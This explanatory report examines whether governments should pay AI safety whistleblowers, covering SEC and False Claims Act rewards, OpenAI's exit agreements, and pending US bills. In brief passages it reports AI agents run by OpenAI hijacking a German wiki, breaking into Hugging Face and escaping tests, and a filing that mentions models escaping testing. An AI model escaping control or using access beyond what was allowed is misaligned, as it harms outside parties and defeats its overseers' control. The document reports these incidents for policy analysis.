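# Monetary rewards for AI safety whistleblowers

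## What whistleblower rewards are and why they are proposed for AI companies

A whistleblower reward is money that a government pays someone for a report of wrongdoing that proved useful. US agencies already pay such rewards for reports of securities fraud, commodities fraud, money laundering and fraud on federal programs. Some researchers and advocates propose that governments also pay insiders who report safety violations or dangers at AI companies, especially frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Insiders here are current or former employees, contractors and outside evaluators with nonpublic knowledge of a developer's conduct.

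### Protection and payment

Whistleblower law can do two things for an insider. It can shield the person from punishment, and it can pay.

Anti-retaliation protection forbids employers from punishing people for reporting and gives workers remedies if they do. US workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety have it under industry-specific laws (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*). There is no equivalent federal law for staff of AI companies. To qualify for protection, a worker usually needs reasonable cause to believe the allegation and must disclose something the law covers. California's general statute covers illegal acts, while New York also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

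US securities law both protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them rewards. Suppose a sales manager who earns $150,000 a year reports her company's fraud, loses her job, and wins her retaliation case a year later. The statute, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, entitles her to her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed ($300,000) with interest, and her legal costs. This part of the law only compensates for retaliation, so she would get nothing under it if the company had left her alone. The reward depends instead on what came of her report. She can collect it even if her employer never learned her name, but she gets no reward if the report led nowhere, even if the company fired her for it.

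The argument for adding monetary rewards starts with the weaknesses of legal protection against retaliation. One weakness is that cases can take years. Wilson and colleagues describe the complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. The federal investigation took nearly four years, and three more passed before he gave a deposition. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the firing to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. Much of what insiders fear also falls short of firing. One AI employee, in an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, expected "subtle,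 indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A whistleblower claiming a reward does not have to prove retaliation.

### How the SEC pays

The standard American model is the reward program of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the US securities markets. Congress created the program in 2010, after the financial crisis.

The statute requires "original information", which must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, be new to the SEC, and not come solely from court hearings, government reports or the news. The whistleblower must also offer it voluntarily, which SEC staff interpret as before any authority has asked for it (*Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). The tip must go to the SEC itself, not just to a newspaper, on a form signed under penalty of perjury. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous can file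 through a lawyer, and one who tells the company first can still qualify by going to the SEC within 120 days. Some people are largely ineligible, including government enforcement staff and company officers who heard of the matter from someone else.

The information must then lead to a successful enforcement action. A tip meets this requirement if it causes the SEC to open an investigation, reopen an old one or follow a new line of inquiry, and the agency wins a case based at least partly on the conduct in the tip. A tip about an investigation already under way counts if it contributes significantly to the result. The action must also bring more than $1 million in monetary sanctions, including penalties, interest and the surrender of illegal profits.

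Once a case passes the threshold, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and whistleblowers have 90 days to claim an award. All the whistleblowers in a case together receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC collects. If the SEC obtains an order for $20 million but the company pays only $12 million before it collapses, the range is $1.2 million to $3.6 million. The SEC chooses the amount within that range, weighing how significant the information was, how much the person helped, and how far an award would deter other violations. A whistleblower can appeal a refusal in court, but not the amount of an award that falls within the range.

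The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a fund that it fills with sanctions it has not passed on to victims, so Congress does not have to vote the money each year. If the fund falls short, the SEC takes the rest from the sanction in the case itself. These rewards are sanction-funded, meaning that the money comes from wrongdoers. In the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

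Other agencies have copied the design. Proskauer's *Existing Federal Whistleblower Reward Programs*, a law firm's table from 2024, lists the same $1 million threshold and top rate of 30 percent for the commodities regulator, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering program and a Justice Department pilot, though the Justice Department pays a lower rate on forfeitures above $100 million. One drawback is that an SEC whistleblower may have to wait for a reward until every appeal in the case has ended. Viviani (2026), in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*, reports that the Justice Department announced another program in October 2026, for healthcare offenses and fraud on government programs, designed to pay a sizable part of the reward much sooner.

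Another approach is the qui tam suit, in which a whistleblower, known as a relator, sues in the government's name under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. The government then has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*. If it declines, the relator can proceed alone and receive up to 30 percent of the recovery. If it steps in, the cap is lower and the floor is 15 percent, according to *Relator's Share*, a guide from the anti-fraud group TAF. Relators filed a record 1,297 such cases in fiscal 2025 (National Law Review, *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money*, 2026). A relator can go to court even if the government declines the case, whereas an SEC whistleblower can give the agency information but cannot make it act. But a relator can sue only over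 a false claim on government money, and selling a dangerous product to the public is not in itself such a claim.

### Why insiders matter at frontier developers

Frontier developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, guard their systems against theft, and decide for themselves when a model is ready. Several publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit severe risks. Outsiders can read these frameworks but usually cannot check whether developers follow them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the only people able to identify a model's risks will often be those who helped create it.

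Governments can also get information through outside audits, registration rules and mandatory incident reports. Bullock and Arnold acknowledged these options but observed in 2025 that the US had mostly not made them compulsory. Wilson and colleagues give further reasons why government lags behind industry, especially in AI: models improve quickly, their workings are opaque even to their makers, and few officials have the technical training to judge them. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

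Events in 2026 gave the argument some support. AI agents run by OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, but the public found out only when independent researchers uncovered it, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. OpenAI also disclosed a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only after Hugging Face had announced it. Koch (2026) criticizes this in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a polemic written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three are advocates who help AI whistleblowers. Both incidents came out because the agents had left traces on other people's computers. An alarming test result, or a decision to release a model over the evaluators' objections, leaves traces only in the company's own files and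 in the memory of the people who were there.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The risk those people take by talking became public in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo had spent two years at OpenAI on governance and safety, mainly forecasting, and resigned because he thought the company was neglecting safety in a rush to build more powerful models. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, describes what followed in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. On May 11 he wrote online that the equity he was giving up came to about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

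Six days later the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. Kokotajlo kept his shares because of press attention rather than a legal right, and when he refused to sign, he could not have known that he would keep them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements.

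On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because those deal with illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up an anonymous reporting process, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

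The signatories wanted protection from retaliation, and none of their four demands is for money. Most of the legislation that followed has also aimed at protection. Yet Kokotajlo's story is also the clearest argument for payment, since it shows how much money an insider at a frontier developer may have to risk. A more recent case shows the limits of that argument. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity would have vested, to warn that AI could kill everyone. But Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He left by choice and had no violation to report, so neither an anti-retaliation law nor an SEC-style reward would have covered his loss.

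An insider's legal protection and eligibility for a reward also depend on whom they tell. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. They deny going beyond their jobs. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, said California law generally protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. The SEC likewise pays only people who bring their information to it.

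### How bug bounties differ

Software companies have long paid bug bounties, cash prizes for outside hackers who find security flaws and report them to the company. Safety bounties are similar prizes for people who get an AI model to behave in harmful or unintended ways. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* describes an early example, a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked for feedback on problematic answers from ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. The report also recommends bounties run by independent organizations or governments, with prizes of up to $1 million.

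A bug bounty hunter looks for flaws in a product, normally with its maker's permission, and the maker often pays and may require secrecy. A whistleblower reports what people did, usually against the company's wishes, and the government pays. Both reports can concern the same flaw. For example, a member of the public with ordinary access might discover that a model will help plan a cyberattack, but only an insider could report that the company's own evaluators had found this a month before release and that managers released the model anyway.

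### What sets AI apart from securities fraud

The first of four problems with copying the SEC model is that AI developers have so far faced few fines. Rewards under that model are a share of what the government collects. For a reward to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk, the government would have to collect about $6.7 million at the top rate of 30 percent, or $20 million at the bottom rate of 10 percent.

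The harm may also not have happened yet. The SEC accepts tips about violations that are about to occur, but it pays rewards out of money it has collected. The most valuable report about an AI model would come before release and prevent the damage, which might also prevent any large penalty. The report's value would then have to be estimated.

Reports about AI are also hard to verify. The SEC's staff favor tips that identify particular fraudulent transactions or point to documents that prove the fraud. An AI evaluator may have documents too, but the main claim in the report is often a judgment, such as that a model's safeguards are too easy to get around. Competent colleagues may disagree with that judgment, and an agency with few technical staff will struggle to determine who is right.

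Lastly, dangerous conduct may be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests reveal that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could evade, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. Whistleblower protections can cover such cases by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific danger". Federal employees already have this protection, and a pending bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend it to AI staff. Under the SEC model, however, the agency would have no violation to charge, and so no monetary sanction to share with the employee who spoke up, unless the misleading statements amounted to fraud on investors.

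## Rewards that AI insiders can already claim

No US reward program covers AI safety as such. An insider can collect a reward only if the safety failure is also an offense that an existing program covers, usually a lie to investors or to the federal government.

Suppose a frontier developer promises to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, then releases the model without running the test. Whether an engineer who learns of this can claim a reward depends mostly on who received the promise.

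| Route | What triggers a payment | Who pays | Insider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC program | A securities violation, such as deceiving investors, that brings more than $1 million in sanctions | The SEC, from sanctions it has collected | 10 to 30 percent |
| False Claims Act suit | A knowingly false claim for federal money | The government, from what the company pays back | 15 to 30 percent |
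| Justice Department corporate awards | A crime on the department's list that leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million | The Justice Department, from the forfeited assets | Up to 30 percent |

### Deceiving investors

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to their decision to buy shares. This applies to private companies raising venture funding as well as listed ones. If the developer told investors that it tests every model for biological weapons risk, then sold them shares after skipping the test, the engineer could report a possible fraud to the SEC. The engineer would have no such claim, however dangerous the model, if the developer had told investors nothing about testing, or if it had run the test and disclosed an alarming result before selling the shares.

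The SEC has brought few AI cases, and they have concerned exaggerated claims about AI products. In 2024 it settled with two investment advisers that had made misleading statements about their use of AI, according to *AI Whistleblowers*, a guide by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), Debevoise, which advises companies, counted one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership as of March 2026. No SEC award or settlement over a false statement about AI safety has become public.

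### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

The best-known attempt to use the SEC program against a frontier developer concerned OpenAI's employment contracts. In June 2024, soon after the press exposed the company's exit agreements, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the agency. On July 1 their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair urging an investigation, and newspapers reported on the letter within two weeks.

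The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) lists the contract terms that the whistleblowers objected to. OpenAI's ban on criticizing the company made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and they had to keep the agreements secret. They also had to give up the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

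A gag agreement is itself a violation of Rule 21F-17, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had neglected safety. Fines under the rule can be large enough for the reward to matter to an insider. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm $18 million over confidentiality terms it had imposed on clients. A fine of that size would support a reward of $1.8 million to $5.4 million, at least about as much as Kokotajlo's equity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024), the whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

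Wilson and colleagues describe another argument in the complaint that relates more closely to safety. The employees alleged that OpenAI had failed to meet its public safety commitments and had therefore misled investors about material facts. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Grassley (2024), the Republican senator who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, cited press reports that the company's safety team had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. A case on those facts would have shown whether a rushed safety test can amount to securities fraud.

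Two and a half years on, there is no public sign that the SEC has charged OpenAI or given an award to the people who complained. Their lawyer said in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Grassley asked OpenAI that August how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. Wilson and colleagues described the matter as unresolved in June 2025. The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and dropped it. OpenAI maintains that it has fixed the agreements, and Debevoise reports that the SEC now puts less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17.

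### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which makes it easier for its staff to build a securities claim. A listed company must publish regular reports on its business and main risks, so insiders have more statements to check against the facts. The buyers now include ordinary savers, whom the SEC prioritizes. The SEC can also use the share price to measure what investors lost once the truth came out.

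A stock market listing also gives employees more legal protection. Wilson and colleagues explain that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or the government. An Anthropic engineer who told a manager that the company had misled shareholders about the skipped test would now have that protection, but would not earn a reward for the report.

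Disclosure also weakens an insider's case, however. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic spent about 90 pages on risk and told investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, its possible liability for what AI agents do, and models that had escaped testing, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). Investors can hardly claim later that they were not warned of these risks. An insider would need something more specific, such as an incident that the company knew about and left out, or a safeguard that it described but did not have. A general warning that testing might fail would not excuse a false statement that a particular test had taken place.

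The SEC must then choose to bring the case, and it now brings few against public companies. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports figures from Cornerstone Research and New York University for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The SEC started 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, down from 56 the year before. Only 63 percent of the defendants who settled had to pay anything. The median settlement was $1 million and the average $12 million. Roughly half of the settlements that involved money were therefore too small for a whistleblower award. From an average settlement, the engineer would receive between $1.2 million and $3.6 million.

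The agency's priorities also lie elsewhere. In its results for the year, the SEC (2026) highlighted a new working group on Ponzi schemes, impersonation scams and other frauds against ordinary investors. A missing AI test has little in common with such cases, unless the company's shares fell sharply when the news came out. Awards have also been uneven. The SEC refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but by the end of the year it had paid out more than twice the previous year's total of $60 million, as Smoak reports.

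### Misdescribing AI sold to the government

The False Claims Act covers the skipped test if the developer sold the model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the test. Suppose the agency paid $2 million for the model. The government can recover triple its losses plus fines, according to the law firm Schwabe's guide *Key Compliance Lessons from the DOJ's 2025 False Claims Act Actions*. If a court treated the whole price as lost, the developer would owe $6 million before fines. The engineer's share would be $900,000 to $1.5 million if the government took over the case, and up to $1.8 million if the engineer won it alone. If the developer sold the model only to the public, the engineer would have no claim under this law.

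Such a case would be hard to prove. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect most AI suits to concern false descriptions of a model, such as inflated accuracy figures or claims that hide bias or weak data security. The whistleblower would first have to show that the description was false, which is difficult when a model's performance varies and the contract describes it loosely. They would also have to show that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored that it was. Developers often cannot explain their own models' behavior, so a company could argue that it didn't know about a flaw. Finally, the false description must be material, meaning that it would have affected the government's decision to pay. An agency that knowingly buys an experimental technology may have accepted that it will sometimes fail.

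The skipped test avoids part of this problem because whether the company ran it is a matter of record, not a judgment about the model's safety, and the people who were supposed to run it know the answer. The company would still dispute materiality, arguing that the agency would have bought the model anyway. The engineer would have a stronger case if the contract made the test a condition of payment.

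The closest existing settlements concern cybersecurity, where contractors also certify their own compliance. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 on the required security standard, but a government audit in 2024 put the real score below zero. It agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026) describes a case started by a whistleblower, in which two related companies paid $13 million to settle allegations that they had not met the security terms of their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The whistleblower would receive between $1.95 million and $3.25 million under the standard range of 15 to 25 percent for cases the government joins. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working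 as Enforcement Triples* counts nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million in total. One was with a genomics company that had sold federal agencies sequencing machines with software vulnerabilities for seven years.

Software that endangers patients has also led to a settlement. Phillips & Cohen describe the Justice Department's 2020 case against Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records. The government alleged that a drug company paid Practice Fusion to show doctors more prompts in its software, which led to more opioid prescriptions. The federal interest came from kickbacks and medically unnecessary treatment. No False Claims Act settlement over the safety testing of a general-purpose AI model has become public.

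More contracts may soon contain promises that a developer could break. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, issued a standard AI clause for new contracts, effective October 19, 2026. The clause helps a whistleblower only if the clause or the rest of the contract requires something relevant to safety and the company falsely claims to have done it.

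This route also depends on the government remaining a customer. The Defense Department removed Anthropic from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court backed the decision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. An Anthropic employee could still sue over false claims in past sales to the department, but there would be no new false claims to report while the exclusion lasts.

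The suits face some political and legal risk. Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to dismiss more of them. Defendants also argue that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit rejected a version of that argument based on how officials are appointed, and sent two other versions back to the trial court. In its newsletter *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court. Anyone drafting an AI reward law that relies on private suits should allow for the possibility that the Court strikes them down.

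### The Justice Department's corporate awards

The Justice Department began its corporate whistleblower pilot in 2024 to fill gaps between the other programs. The pilot pays whistleblowers a share of the criminal proceeds that a company forfeits. According to Debevoise, the main conditions are that the information is true and new to the government, the whistleblower did not take part in the crime, and no other reward program applies. The pilot covers only listed subjects, including corruption, certain financial crimes, healthcare fraud and, since 2025, fraud in federal procurement.

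AI safety is not on the list, so a safety concern qualifies only when it involves a listed crime. If the developer bribed a federal official to overlook the skipped test and later forfeited $10 million in profits, the engineer could receive up to $3 million. If executives overruled their evaluators and released the model, there would be no listed crime and nothing to forfeit. Since 2024 the department has told prosecutors to ask how a company tests and monitors its AI when they judge its compliance program. Weak controls may therefore count against a company that has committed a crime, but they are not themselves a crime. The department's October 2026 program for healthcare offenses and government fraud does not cover the skipped test at an ordinary commercial developer either. No pilot award for a report about AI safety has become public.

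### What the existing routes leave out

There is a reasonable case that these programs are enough. They already have staff, rules and money, and an insider can use them without waiting for Congress. Frontier developers raise enormous sums from investors. Many also want government contracts, and several have made detailed public promises about safety. An insider who can prove that a developer broke one of those promises may well have a claim. Because the programs pay only for reports of lies, officials also don't have to decide how dangerous a model is.

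Wilson and colleagues point out the main weakness of the securities theory. If a developer made no public safety commitments, its employees would have nothing to report under the theory, even if it built a model with a high risk of causing harm. A developer can reduce its exposure by promising less, and a careful company that publishes a precise testing plan gives its staff more grounds for a claim than a rival that publishes vague intentions.

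California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). Because investors can read these documents, a false one could support an SEC claim as well as a state case. However, developers still have a lot of freedom over what they commit to, and the law gives whistleblowers protection and a reporting channel but no reward.

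A developer can also escape these programs by telling investors and federal customers exactly how dangerous its model is before releasing it, because it has then deceived neither. The people at risk may be neither shareholders nor customers, and these programs do not measure the potential harm to them. In the False Claims Act example above, the engineer's reward would be the same whether the untested model was harmless or could help someone start an epidemic, because it is calculated from the $2 million the agency paid.

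Recent disputes over AI safety have mostly not gone through the reward programs. In June 2026, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a retaliation suit rather than a claim for a reward, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. As in the example of the skipped test, the company allegedly broke a promise about safety. But the state is suing under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws, which set aside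 no share of the penalties for informants, so an OpenAI employee who supplied the decisive evidence would receive nothing from the judgment if California won.

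## What has been proposed for AI

Few people have made detailed proposals for paying AI whistleblowers. The most detailed is by Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the think tank RAND. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report AI chip smuggling. The main congressional bill for staff at AI companies would protect whistleblowers but not pay them, and the groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers have concentrated on improving that protection.

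### A study of 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a central office that would take in tips about AI companies, investigate them, and offer rewards and protection to the people who sent them. They think it could help enforce domestic AI rules, catch illegal chip exports, and detect governments that cheat on future international agreements about AI. They know of only one other paper on AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own study of what real whistleblowers did and why.

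Beri drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy. He typically spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each, reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motives. He left a field open if the evidence was unclear, so many results are ranges. Employers certainly retaliated in 17 of the 30 cases and may have done so in three more, a rate of 57 to 67 percent.

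Motives are the hardest information to record because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as selfless. Beri compared accounts from several people, considered the position of colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet, and published the evidence for each judgment. He counted a financial motive if the person could expect money from outside, such as a share of a qui tam recovery, or from their employer, as an auditor might for finding a problem, even if no money arrived.

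| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encouraged reporting** | | | |
| Moral conviction | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| **Discouraged reporting** | | | |
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |

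At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and 27 percent had a financial one. Many had several motives. Money could have been the only motive for just one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, 43 to 57 percent suffered damage to their careers, and at least four people received death threats. Between 17 and 30 percent ended up better off professionally.

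All 30 are people whose reports succeeded and became well known, and Beri and Baker acknowledge both biases. Only 13 percent sought anonymity, for instance, which probably reflects which cases become famous more than how whistleblowers in general behave. The missing cases matter even more for reward design, because a reward is supposed to reach people who know something and would otherwise keep quiet, and a list of famous whistleblowers leaves them out. Beri collected some information about silent colleagues, but it was too patchy to publish as data. The sample is also small, and Beri built the dataset himself, so the findings on motive rest largely on one person's reading of the sources.

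Beri and Baker cite some outside support for the finding about moral motives. In a 2010 study by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, people who had brought False Claims Act suits against drug companies named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they stood to receive a share of any recovery.

The 27 percent figure is a poor measure of how much rewards would matter, because hardly anyone in the sample could have claimed one. Beri and Baker count only four people who used a formal process that might have paid them. One, John Barnett of the Boeing case, filed a retaliation complaint, which could not have earned him a reward. The other three sued under the False Claims Act, two of them successfully. In 43 percent of the cases the wrongdoer was a government body, so those cases would rarely have produced a fine to share.

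Most of the paper's support for rewards therefore comes from other research. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. They also cite economic models by Yehonatan Givati that predict the same effect, and the SEC program, which brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. None of this evidence concerns AI companies, where insiders may have far more to lose than the typical experiment participant.

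### A share of the sanction, or more

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction. They start from the SEC's 10 to 30 percent and suggest a higher percentage unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference. In Givati's model, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower loses by reporting it. Beri and Baker think both are unusually high in AI. Breaking a rule could give a company a lead over its rivals, and an employee who reports it could lose a lucrative career in a small industry where news spreads quickly. As a sign of how much companies will pay for staff, they cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered people at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million.

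Their one upper limit is that the reward must be smaller than the sanction. If a company faced a $10 million fine and the informant could collect $12 million, the two could agree to break the law, report it and split the $2 million left over.

Suppose a law had required the skipped test and the regulator collected a $10 million fine. At the SEC's rates, the engineer would receive $1 million to $3 million. Only an award in the upper half of that range would cover what Kokotajlo stood to lose at OpenAI, which shows why Beri and Baker want larger fines or a larger share for whistleblowers.

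If no law required the test, the engineer would get nothing. Beri and Baker designed their office to uncover breaches of AI regulation, so the scheme needs both rules and serious fines. Other proposals include fine-insured bounties, which are paid from a large fine that the wrongdoer must insure against, and private compensation for insiders. These address how to fund rewards more than the lack of rules.

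Beri and Baker also suggest that some people, such as auditors, should perhaps not qualify for the full reward because they already have an incentive to find wrongdoing. That may be sensible for an accounting firm, but it would be risky for AI if officials treated outside evaluators as auditors. An evaluator the developer had hired to run the biological weapons test would be among the first to know that it never took place. Evaluators also depend on developers for their next contract, which gives them a reason to stay silent that a reward could help offset.

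The rest of their advice concerns the office itself. It should accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and protect whistleblowers' identities with strong computer security. People who face threats of violence should have access to witness protection, and foreign informants could receive S visas, which the US grants to people who help with criminal investigations. The office should also have a body that advises people before they report, because an employee may not know, for example, whether an unreleased system counts as high-risk under the law.

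Staffing matters because an office that cannot sort its tips will discourage people from sending them. In fiscal 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC had only 30 to 50 employees sorting those tips. An AI office would presumably receive fewer tips, but each would take more technical skill to judge.

Beri and Baker also warn against starting with a very generous program, because AI companies might point to it as a reason to resist audits or other regulation. They suggest that gradually expanding the program to cover more laws may work better.

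### Protection without payment in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, the lead sponsor, and senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor. The protection would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law.

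A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the remedies that securities law provides, such as double back pay, as well as compensatory damages. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or to force the worker into arbitration first.

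The bill has no reward clause, so an engineer who told Congress about the skipped test would receive nothing unless the developer retaliated. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes widening the bill to cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. That change would clearly cover the skipped test but would not add a reward.

Luskin, who used to work in whistleblower law, also says the reward is missing because Congress typically offers monetary awards only when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not yet done for AI. The SEC program fits this explanation, since it came from the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad overhaul of financial regulation. But the nuclear and airline industries have had detailed federal safety rules for decades, and the whistleblower laws Congress passed for their workers in 1978 and 2000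 offer protection but no rewards.

A more practical obstacle is that S. 1792 would create no fine. Any relief a court ordered under it would go to a worker who had suffered retaliation, so the government would collect no money to share with an informant. Lawmakers who wanted to add a reward would have to fund it from the federal budget, attach it to fines under another law, or create a new offense for AI developers.

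In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the idea its best chance of reaching a vote. They add that the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft on AI regulation, contains its own whistleblower protections. If S. 1792 does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

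### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

Congress has gone further on AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. In July 2025, the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal urging BIS to pay people who report illegal chip exports to foreign adversaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner had already introduced a bill to create such a reward program.

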